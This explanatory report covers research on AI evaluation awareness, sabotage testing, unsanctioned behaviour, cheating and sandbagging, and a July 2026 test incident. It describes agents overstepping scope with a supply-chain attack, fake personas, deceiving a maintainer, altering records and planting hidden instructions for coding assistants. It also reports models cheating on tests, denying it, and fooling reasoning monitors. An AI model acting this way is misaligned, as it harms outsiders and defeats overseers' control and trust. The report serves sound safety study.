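The other way is to ask the model directly. Researchers show it two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is the test, or they ask at the end of a single transcript whether it came from a test. The real-use transcripts are records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code.

Counting unprompted remarks gives a lower bound on how often a model suspects a test, because it may suspect one and not say so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. Asking directly probably gives something closer to an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when prompted may not think about it otherwise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. Three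 of its authors took part as institute staff, and Anthropic supplied most of the computing power.

A model can recognise a test by its surroundings, such as a fake-looking reply from a computer, or by the task itself. To separate these two clues, the institute took ordinary tasks from its staff's records and ran them again in its simulation. In 2025 models could barely tell the copies from the originals. The best scored 62%, where guessing would give 50%. They still recognised the sabotage scenarios reliably, often because the stakes were so high. The institute concluded that it had mostly fixed the surroundings but that the task remained a problem.

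Part of that conclusion has not held up. In July 2026 the institute asked the question again with better prompts, and accuracy on copies of ordinary tasks ranged from 72% for Opus 4.7 to 95% for Opus 5. The prompts explain some of the rise, and the newer models are probably also better at spotting fakes. The simulated surroundings still contain clues, and agents are good at finding them when they look. In April 2026 the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. UK AISI reported that the agent worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

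When the task itself makes a model suspect a test, the suspicion undermines the results less in one respect. If a company really asked a model to help remove the next version's resistance to shutdown, the model might well suspect a test there as well. A model that behaved well in the simulation because of that suspicion would probably behave well in the company too. This holds only while real tasks look as suspicious as simulated ones. As companies hand over more sensitive research, such work will become routine, and the suspicion may fade.

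The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it showed signs of suspecting a test and in 39% of the others. But in one run it mentioned a simulated test in its reasoning, noted that refusing was likely the right answer, and then followed the unsafe instruction anyway. The runs that look most like tests may also be those with the most obvious dangers, which would produce a similar gap even if suspicion did not change the model's motives.

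Ahlqvist and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by making the simulations more convincing. The evaluator drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. The researchers then asked the tested model to compare the finished transcript with a genuine one. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick it as the genuine one about half the time. The method raised this rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, still far below half.

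The models' behaviour also changed. Sonnet 4.6 typically refused when the simulation announced the harm openly, but it went along with harm hidden in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Overall scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. This suggests that crude simulations can make a model look better than it is, but the method made the requests subtler as well as more believable, so realism may not fully explain the change. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a contrasting study of Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic settings with fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero.

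*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains that a model may even behave worse when it recognises a simulation, because it may do things to people and computers it believes are fake that it would not do to real ones. Evaluation awareness therefore makes a clean result less trustworthy, but it does not show how wrong the result is, or always in which direction.

### What no sabotage in 297 scenarios can show

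Even a perfect test could not show that a model never sabotages its work. Suppose that a model does so with probability *p* on each run, that the runs are independent, and that graders catch every case. The chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n* the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 297 runs it gives:

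3/297 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%

Finding no sabotage in 297 independent runs is compatible with a model that sabotages one task in a hundred. If a company gave such a model 10,000 research tasks a month, the model would sabotage about 100 of them. To lower the upper bound on the sabotage rate to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs with no sabotage.

The institute's 297 scenarios are not a sample of this kind, partly because they are not independent, so even the 1% is not a real upper bound. The researchers built them by combining a limited set of purposes and methods, so a model that behaves well in one scenario is likely to behave well in similar ones. If the 297 scenarios provided only as much information as 30 independent ones (an invented figure), the bound would be 10%.

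The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves instead of drawing them at random from the work that companies give to models, so the bound applies at most to situations like those. Repeating the same scenarios many times would give a more precise rate for those scenarios but no information about others. The choice of scenarios could make the results too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, since the first round deliberately concentrated on provocative topics and everyday research may be less likely to trigger sabotage.

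The count of zero also depends on how well the graders detect sabotage. If they caught only half of it, the upper bound would double to about 2%. A count of zero can change easily, as Opus 4.7's two results on the continuation test showed.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have a tendency to sabotage safety research but act on it only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, or when some untested trigger appeared. More runs would not solve this problem. As a partial remedy, they suggest trying much harder to provoke misbehaviour, by hand or automatically, while keeping the scenarios realistic. Finding no misbehaviour after such a search would be stronger evidence than good behaviour on a fixed list of scenarios.

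## How do testers tell misaligned behaviour from error, pressure or cheating?

Any misbehaviour found by the harder search that Souly and colleagues recommend would be hard to interpret. Researchers who rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves learn that such a scenario exists, but little about how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* records this objection and another, that alarming behaviour often has an innocent explanation. A model that deletes a document recommending its restriction might be protecting itself, but it might instead have received conflicting instructions, misunderstood the task or reacted to something odd in the scenario.

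*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambiguous case in which Claude Opus 4 was sorting a chief executive's messages. A colleague had written to complain that the assistant was biasing the executive's priorities and to ask him to cancel its rollout across the company. Opus 4 dismissed the message, reasoning that a direct message would reach him anyway. It had been told that he would not see dismissed messages unless he searched for them, which he rarely did. The researchers could not tell whether the model was confused, had real grounds that differed from its written reasoning, or wrote the excuse to mislead anyone who checked. Similar justifications were not especially rare.

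Confusion explains other cases less well. In a different test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a security analyst and dismissed a report that a copy of itself had tried to smuggle out its own weights. It then unexpectedly searched the computer for the weights file. According to a summary of its reasoning, it dismissed the report partly to avoid exposure. But the researchers chose this transcript because it was surprising, and the model may have been acting out a role suggested by the dramatic scenario.

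*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, warns against building a case on such episodes. It compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. Summerfield and colleagues thought many of the methods in the scheming research were too loose to support strong claims in either direction. They asked researchers to rely less on anecdotes, state their theories clearly and stop attributing wishes and intentions to models without good grounds. They also asked for control conditions, which are comparison runs that differ only in the suspected cause. Conversations with Summerfield helped to shape the UK institute's reply, the propensity inference study of April 2026.

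### Eleven environments and twelve factors

Järviniemi and colleagues measured what they call unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own initiative in ways that violate norms or human intentions. They avoid the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's own values caused the behaviour. Much of what they saw was fairly mild.

The researchers built 11 environments from six basic scenarios, most set in offices. Each environment gives the model one opportunity to do something unsanctioned. For example, a model acting as a spam filter can classify a genuine security alert as junk, and one acting as an email assistant can fail to send a message its user asked for. In every environment, a second language model checks for one specific act the researchers described in advance, such as suppressing a particular message.

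The researchers then varied 12 features of the surroundings, which they call factors.

| Factor | Kind | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the model's instructions give it a goal |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether people in the scenario want something at odds with that goal |
| Threat | Strategic | Whether the model faces replacement, a lesser threat or none |
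| Oversight | Strategic | Whether a person will review its actions |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Non-strategic | Whether its instructions warn against unwanted acts or encourage creativity |
| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | Whether it should act alone or consult people |
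| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | How it should think about the task |
| Filler | Non-strategic | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Date | Non-strategic | The calendar date of the scenario |
| Reasoning label | Non-strategic | The name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

The strategic factors come from the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. An agent reasoning this way would care whether anyone was watching and whether its act would work, but would have no reason to care about the date. The researchers admit that the line between the two groups of factors is a judgement call.

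The study collected 628,653 runs from 23 models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For each run, a program drew the settings at random and independently of one another, so any consistent difference between runs with and without a goal conflict points to the conflict as the cause.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured changes in behaviour because the rate of a behaviour can mislead on its own. If a new model interferes with its shutdown less often than an older one, it may care less about its own survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. Testers can separate these explanations by varying whether interference would keep the model running. If the model interferes just as often when this would not keep it running, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

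### How to read an odds ratio

The researchers estimated the effect of each factor with a Bayesian generalised linear model. The model adds up the factors' contributions and converts the total into the probability of an unsanctioned act. Because it is Bayesian, the analysis starts from a loose assumption about how large each effect might be and updates it with the data, producing a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each effect.

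The model works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In simplified notation, it is:

log(odds) = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂

Here *b* is the starting level for a given AI model in a given environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. An odds ratio is the number that multiplies the odds when a setting changes.

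If a hypothetical assistant hides a message in 10% of runs without a goal conflict, its odds of hiding it are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. A goal conflict with an odds ratio of 1.5 raises those odds to about 0.17, or a probability of about 14%. For an assistant that hides the message half the time without a conflict, the same odds ratio raises the odds from 1 to 1.5 and the probability from 50% to 60%.

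AISI explains an odds ratio of 1.5 as multiplying the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. This is a good approximation when the behaviour is rare, but at a rate of 50% it would give 75% instead of the correct 60%. The researchers prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

### Avoiding circular analysis

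The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the tests. They had to rewrite the environments to elicit it, sometimes making around a dozen changes, which left the study open to the objection it was meant to answer.

The danger is circular analysis, in which researchers choose a test because of its results and then treat the same results as evidence. Suppose that threats have no effect on a model, and that it misbehaves in 2% of runs whatever the scenario. Researchers who try 20 versions of a threatening scenario, with 50 runs of each, will probably find at least one that shows 6% or more by luck. If they keep that version and run it again without the threat, the rate will tend to fall back towards 2%, and the threat will appear to have caused the difference. (These numbers are invented, but the effect is a familiar one that statisticians call regression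 to the mean.)

To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on randomly drawn combinations of settings, so that they did not tune the environments to the combination they expected to be worst. They also picked the AI models for these tests at random. They published their research questions and planned analysis before collecting the data, and later listed where they had departed from the plan.

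The researchers expected more misbehaviour under certain settings and sampled those more often, so 75% of runs had a goal conflict and in 85% the unsanctioned act would have worked. Feedback for the rewrites therefore came more often from those settings, which could still exaggerate the estimated effects in the expected direction. The researchers judged this a minor problem.

These precautions make the comparisons between settings fairer, but they do not make the scenarios typical of real work. About 21% of all runs ended in unsanctioned behaviour. That figure has almost no meaning outside the study because it depends on how hard the researchers tried to provoke the behaviour and which tests they ran most. The study responded to the objection about innocent explanations, but it adds little evidence about how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

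### What explained the behaviour

Strategic and non-strategic factors contributed roughly equally. Among the 17 of 23 models with enough data for an estimate, the strategic share averaged slightly above half and mostly fell between 30% and 70%.

To calculate the strategic factors' share, the researchers measured how much better their statistical model predicted behaviour when it included the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors or both. In a hypothetical example, the strategic factors alone improve the prediction by 60 points, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors therefore add 60 points if they are included first and 50 if they are added after the non-strategic ones. The average is 55 points out of 100, so their share is 55%.

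AISI acknowledges that this figure depends heavily on which factors the researchers chose. If they had included another influential kind of instruction among the non-strategic factors, the strategic share would have been lower. Järviniemi and colleagues are not sure whether half is high or low.

Of the individual factors, models were most sensitive to having a goal, a conflict over that goal, warnings against unwanted acts, and instructions about acting alone or consulting people. When giving a model a goal or adding a conflict had a clear effect in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time, which is too consistent to be explained by one scenario or one model.

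Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything made little difference to the models' behaviour. It should have mattered a great deal to a model that was carefully working out the consequences, so the result is some evidence against calculated scheming. The models seem to have responded more to whatever stood out in the story. However, the scenarios described conflicts and threats over several paragraphs and often only hinted that an act would fail, so the models may have missed the hint.

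The researchers found no clear trend in how much strategic factors mattered as models became more capable. But they found some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts, which would be worrying if it meant that these models try harder to achieve their own aims.

Much of that evidence came from one environment, in which an employee asks an email assistant to send a message opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the decision is urgent. Without a goal conflict, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the message. When there was a conflict, they often asked the employee to confirm first, and the run counted as unsanctioned behaviour because the message had not gone out. Many managers would want an assistant to check before reopening a decision company leaders had already approved.

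Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four environments where the behaviour was easiest to interpret as innocent, including this one. The effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, and strategic factors explained less of those models' behaviour. The rising sensitivity may therefore largely reflect increased caution. AISI's summary reports the trend and the variation between models but omits this check.

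Error inflated the results in another of the four. Models had to review records of earlier tests for signs of cheating and decide whether to halt the release of an AI system. Many never opened all the files. Llama 3.3 70B recommended going ahead in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, and a model that does the same thing almost every time, whatever the incentives, is more likely to be careless than scheming. Evaluation awareness also made the count less accurate. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised a test and refused to take part, but the run was still counted as unsanctioned because the model had not passed on the security alert.

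AISI's summary says these results support the claim that earlier one-off findings are "in part indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper is more cautious. It says the work "does not provide direct evidence on the deeper questions" about misalignment and scheming, because the researchers did not manage to model what the AI systems believed or were trying to achieve.

The paper's wording fits the evidence better. The goals in the study came from the researchers' instructions, and nearly nine runs in ten included such a goal. When a model is told to put business results first and then withholds an email that might cost the company money, it is dealing with two conflicting instructions. Its operators would still want to know about this behaviour, because companies often give agents conflicting instructions, but it doesn't show that the model has aims of its own.

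### Cheating on cyber tests

Cheating is easier to identify, because a test has written rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and analyses the cyber ones in detail.

In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Since hacking is the task, the institute has to define which hacking is allowed. It counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Common examples were searching the internet for a published solution, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. The label does not imply an intention to deceive.

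All five models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's rate was between those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), each model had 475 runs, so GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 67 of them and Mythos Preview in about 37. With samples of that size, the gap between the two highest rates could easily be chance, but the gap between the highest and the lowest probably is not.

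The true rates may be higher. A language model searched the run records for cheating, and it may have missed some cases even though institute staff checked it against examples they had found by hand. The percentages include failed attempts to cheat.

Pressure may have contributed to a model's behaviour in one test, which the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which greater pressure also led to more misaligned actions. Even if pressure explains such behaviour, it is still worrying, because agents at work will also meet impossible tasks, and their operators need them to give up or ask for help.

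When asked whether they had cheated, models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they called the action permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, but in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Misunderstanding cannot explain those runs, so they are the best evidence in the study that models sometimes break rules knowingly.

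The institute took a firmer position in October 2026, after investigating an incident in its own testing that July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* recommends that testers treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

### Instructions and test scores

If models cheat because the rules are unclear, clearer rules should stop them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested this on 22 models, using 23 cyber tasks and three versions of the instructions. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% with the strictest, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

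Cheating therefore fell by about three-quarters. The clearer rules probably corrected some misunderstandings, but the harshest version also threatened a penalty, so deterrence may explain part of the drop. The remaining 8.5% happened despite an explicit ban, so unclear rules can't plausibly explain it. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it, and the methods shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system.

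Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. With ordinary instructions, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some individual scores were up to five times too high. The lower figure probably understates the models' ability, since a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the task honestly. The true figure is likely to lie between the two.

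The UK institute (AISI) reads the transcripts behind all its published capability results to keep cheating from inflating them, and to its knowledge none of those results includes undetected cheating. This checking takes time, which is scarce before a model's release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

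In the July study, more capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute concluded that training methods matter a good deal, as well as ability. The study's five models, from two developers, are weak evidence for that, but later tests of more companies' models also support it. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 75% or more for the Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek models, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's authors, said that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes limit cheating.

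The security company Gray Swan measures a related behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score without doing the task that the score is meant to reflect. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, from December 2026, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5 scored 11% on one test and 4.1% on the other, so a single rate reflects the test as much as the model. But the gaps between companies are far wider than that, which suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating if they choose to.

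### Deliberate failure and ordinary failure

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and sandbagging makes it look less capable. A model that hid a dangerous ability during testing could reach the public without the necessary precautions.

Most failed tests have ordinary causes. AISI usually reports the share of attempts in which an agent succeeds, but this average can hide what happened in individual runs, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. A transcript, the full record of an agent's messages and actions, may fill dozens of pages. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI staff analysed 6,390 of them and found refusals, faults in tool use and failures characteristic of particular models, all of which can occur without a model failing on purpose.

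Models can fail on purpose when told to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed this experimentally, even with freely downloadable models several generations behind the best. Other research has shown that a model can do worse on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes ten methods the institute has tried for detecting such underperformance. Detection becomes less accurate as tasks become harder, partly because models make more unintentional mistakes, which can look much like deliberate ones.

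The institute also looked for models that underperform without being told to. It ran an automated search through more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to do badly. In a few, a model noticed the test and behaved differently. The search could find only intentions that a model had put into words, and the cheating study later showed that models often break the rules without writing anything about it.

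## What did the UK institute's own testing incident of July 2026 show?

A week after the UK institute published its cheating study, its staff discovered that agents in another cyber test had gone onto the public internet and tried to deceive people who had no connection with the test.

The test ran from 25 to 28 July 2026 and used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into step by step. AISI did 122 runs with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, agents had to take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a piece of hidden data.

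Staff had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. Both choices were common among testers, because a model with filters on and no tools looks less capable than it is. The public does not get the models in this form.

### What the agents did

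In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people install. It proposed a change to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the record of its earlier activity and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people, and left hidden instructions for their AI coding assistants. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

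The agent had picked its targets by mistake. A project's name matched a word from the exercise's theme, and the agent wrongly inferred a connection. Its plan was for the altered software to eventually reach a machine inside the simulated network.

The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of harm to anyone. It conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. A more capable agent might have written a more convincing proposal.

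On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which hides where traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped all related tests, cut off internal access to the most capable models and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, but nobody had been watching the runs as they happened.

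The agents were misaligned, because they acted against the intentions of the people responsible for them, but staff had not lost control, because they could still stop the agents. After the agents were stopped, their accounts and files stayed on GitHub, which hosts the project, until the institute and GitHub removed them. By then other agents had found and used some of this material.

### Counting the actions

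The institute catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, which must have come from the remaining nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

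Mythos 5's rate is about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's. If every run were independent, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance only about one time in 50, by Fisher's exact test. But the runs were not independent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its account details in a public place so that other agents on the same task could use them, and later wrote instructions for working together. Later agents followed these up. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

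If, hypothetically, five of the nine Mythos 5 agents strayed only because they came across an earlier agent's notes, then only four of 43 agents, or about 9%, would have strayed unprompted. The nine runs would reflect how easily this behaviour spreads between agents as much as how often it starts. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions would have been impossible without the abandoned token, but the other, hosting attack code on a server reachable from the internet, did not obviously depend on anyone else.

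The comparison has other weaknesses. The Hacker News points out that the institute has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The lack of incidents among the other five models also means little, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's incident rate would have no incidents in nine independent runs about one time in eight.

The institute says only that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, and that it cannot tell how likely it is elsewhere. That is a reasonable position after a first incident. One agent spending 34 hours trying to deceive strangers shows that this can happen, however many other runs are uneventful.

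### Four partial explanations

The institute attributes the behaviour first to persistence. The agents kept looking for ways to reach a difficult goal, and some of the ways they found involved deceiving people, though nobody had told them to. On this account, the deception was a by-product of trying to finish the task, and the institute found no sign that the agents had any other aim.

A second cause was faulty tasks. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits the earlier case of the agent that attacked testing systems when it faced an unsolvable test. But some agents went beyond the scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended, so the errors cannot fully explain the behaviour.

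The instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI says that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but included no rules on how they could use the internet. The institute had not thought it necessary to forbid attacks on outsiders, because developers train these models to behave acceptably. This only partly excuses the agents, since a human security tester with the same instructions would be very unlikely to take them as permission to invent people and pressure a stranger.

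It is uncertain whether the agent knew that the people were real, according to the institute's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. At one point the agent wrote that it was more likely that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", yet it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. If it believed they were fictional, it misjudged the situation, and testers could reduce the risk by making the boundary of the test clearer. That would help much less if the agent knew they were real or did not care. A researcher at CivAI, a Californian non-profit, took the second view, saying in The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* that Mythos 5 had apparently been aware that its target was a real person, and that Anthropic controls its models less well than it believes.

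### Replaying the attack

The institute ran experiments to try to settle the question. It published the study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, on 23 October. Several of the study's six authors had worked on the earlier sabotage and propensity research.

Agents on long tasks regularly summarize their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers made such a summary of the Mythos 5 run up to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They added statements implying or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with a simulator generating the computer's responses. In others they instead asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

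After about four such edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that ordered the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which the researchers rightly found alarming. But the order did stop it in the other 22, whereas 16 pieces of evidence had not stopped it in any run. That suggests an explicit ban in July would have prevented much of the damage the agents tried to do, though it would not have been a guarantee. With only 25 runs, the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The order was also in a summary that otherwise described a plan of attack, and in one case the model's reasoning mentioned the contradiction. Testers would normally put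 such a rule in the task's main instructions, where a model might obey it more reliably.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most often, and every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning towards the conclusion that lets the task continue.

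The one-sidedness is the best evidence for that reading, since a merely confused agent should sometimes have been confused in the other direction. But it is not conclusive, because the researchers knew the maintainer was real and so could more easily have overlooked weak arguments for that conclusion than against it.

Six of the seven models that the researchers tested in this way frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. As in the continuation tests on sabotage, the other models were continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had made, so they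 may have gone further than they would have on their own.

The replays took place in a simulation, so a model that said its surroundings were fake was right, and editing the replays cannot change that. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the results because it recognised the simulation so often that they did not trust its behaviour there.

### Two accounts of the newer models

Anthropic had access to the same transcripts under an agreement with the institute and ran a separate analysis. It restarted the run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These figures make the problem look much more specific to Mythos 5 than the institute's do. The starting point may explain some of the difference, because a model that has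 yet to begin an attack has more chances to hold back than one that is about to submit the code.

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that some newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they notice when they are being evaluated.

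There is evidence for both explanations. In September, Anthropic reported in a study of incidents in its own tests that adding more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test held out of training. The institute found that Opus 5.5, the one model that never attacked in its replays, more often wrote that it might be undergoing an alignment test, and then usually held back. Both effects could easily be present at once. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence because the company changed the training and measured the result, but a model that had become better at noticing evaluations would also do well on its test.

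The disagreement affects how much the newer models can reassure companies. Their improvement should carry over to ordinary work if training made them more careful, but it may not if they are mainly better at recognising tests.

The two organisations also see monitoring differently. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The institute worries that a model that has convinced itself its victims are fictional can also convince a monitor that reads its reasoning. Anthropic had found the same problem in its own study, where a monitor of that type would have missed a Mythos 5 incident at the company. Its newer systems, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. The practical lesson is to judge an agent by its actions and treat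 its explanations with caution.

The institute announced in August that it intended to commission an independent review, and in October it said it was giving the non-profit METR the transcripts and access needed to carry it out. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Until it does, the public evidence comes from the institute, which ran the test, and the companies that built the models, all of which have an interest in how the incident looks. The institute has been frank about its mistakes, but it also chose what to investigate.

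### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The incident led the institute to include 100 simulated scenarios in its October study. In each, a model works on a cyber challenge and has a chance to attack outsiders through their software. Researchers tested eight recent models on these scenarios and found that others besides Mythos 5 made the same kind of attack.

The institute had already published one such result on 28 September, from tests of GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off, before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created false identities to deceive simulated developers and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

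These rates measure something narrower than the July count, which included any unsanctioned action on the internet, so Astra's 29.2% does not show that it is worse than Mythos 5 was. The comparison with the two earlier OpenAI models is fairer because the institute ran all three in simulations built for the purpose. Astra's rate was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The institute then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. As in Mythos 5's replays, the clear rule helped but was not sufficient, and Astra still occasionally carried out the whole attack.

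Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking was the careful thing to do, and a person would presumably have said no. But companies also leave agents running unattended, and a standard reply that sounds like consent could have the same effect there as in the simulation. Developers could easily fix this by making the automatic reply a refusal whenever an agent asks to act outside its scope.

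OpenAI reached a different conclusion from its own tests, in which Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be correct because OpenAI described behaviour across a range of evaluations, while the institute looked at one tempting situation in a cyber exercise. A model can break rules less often on average but more often in the situation where doing so is most dangerous.

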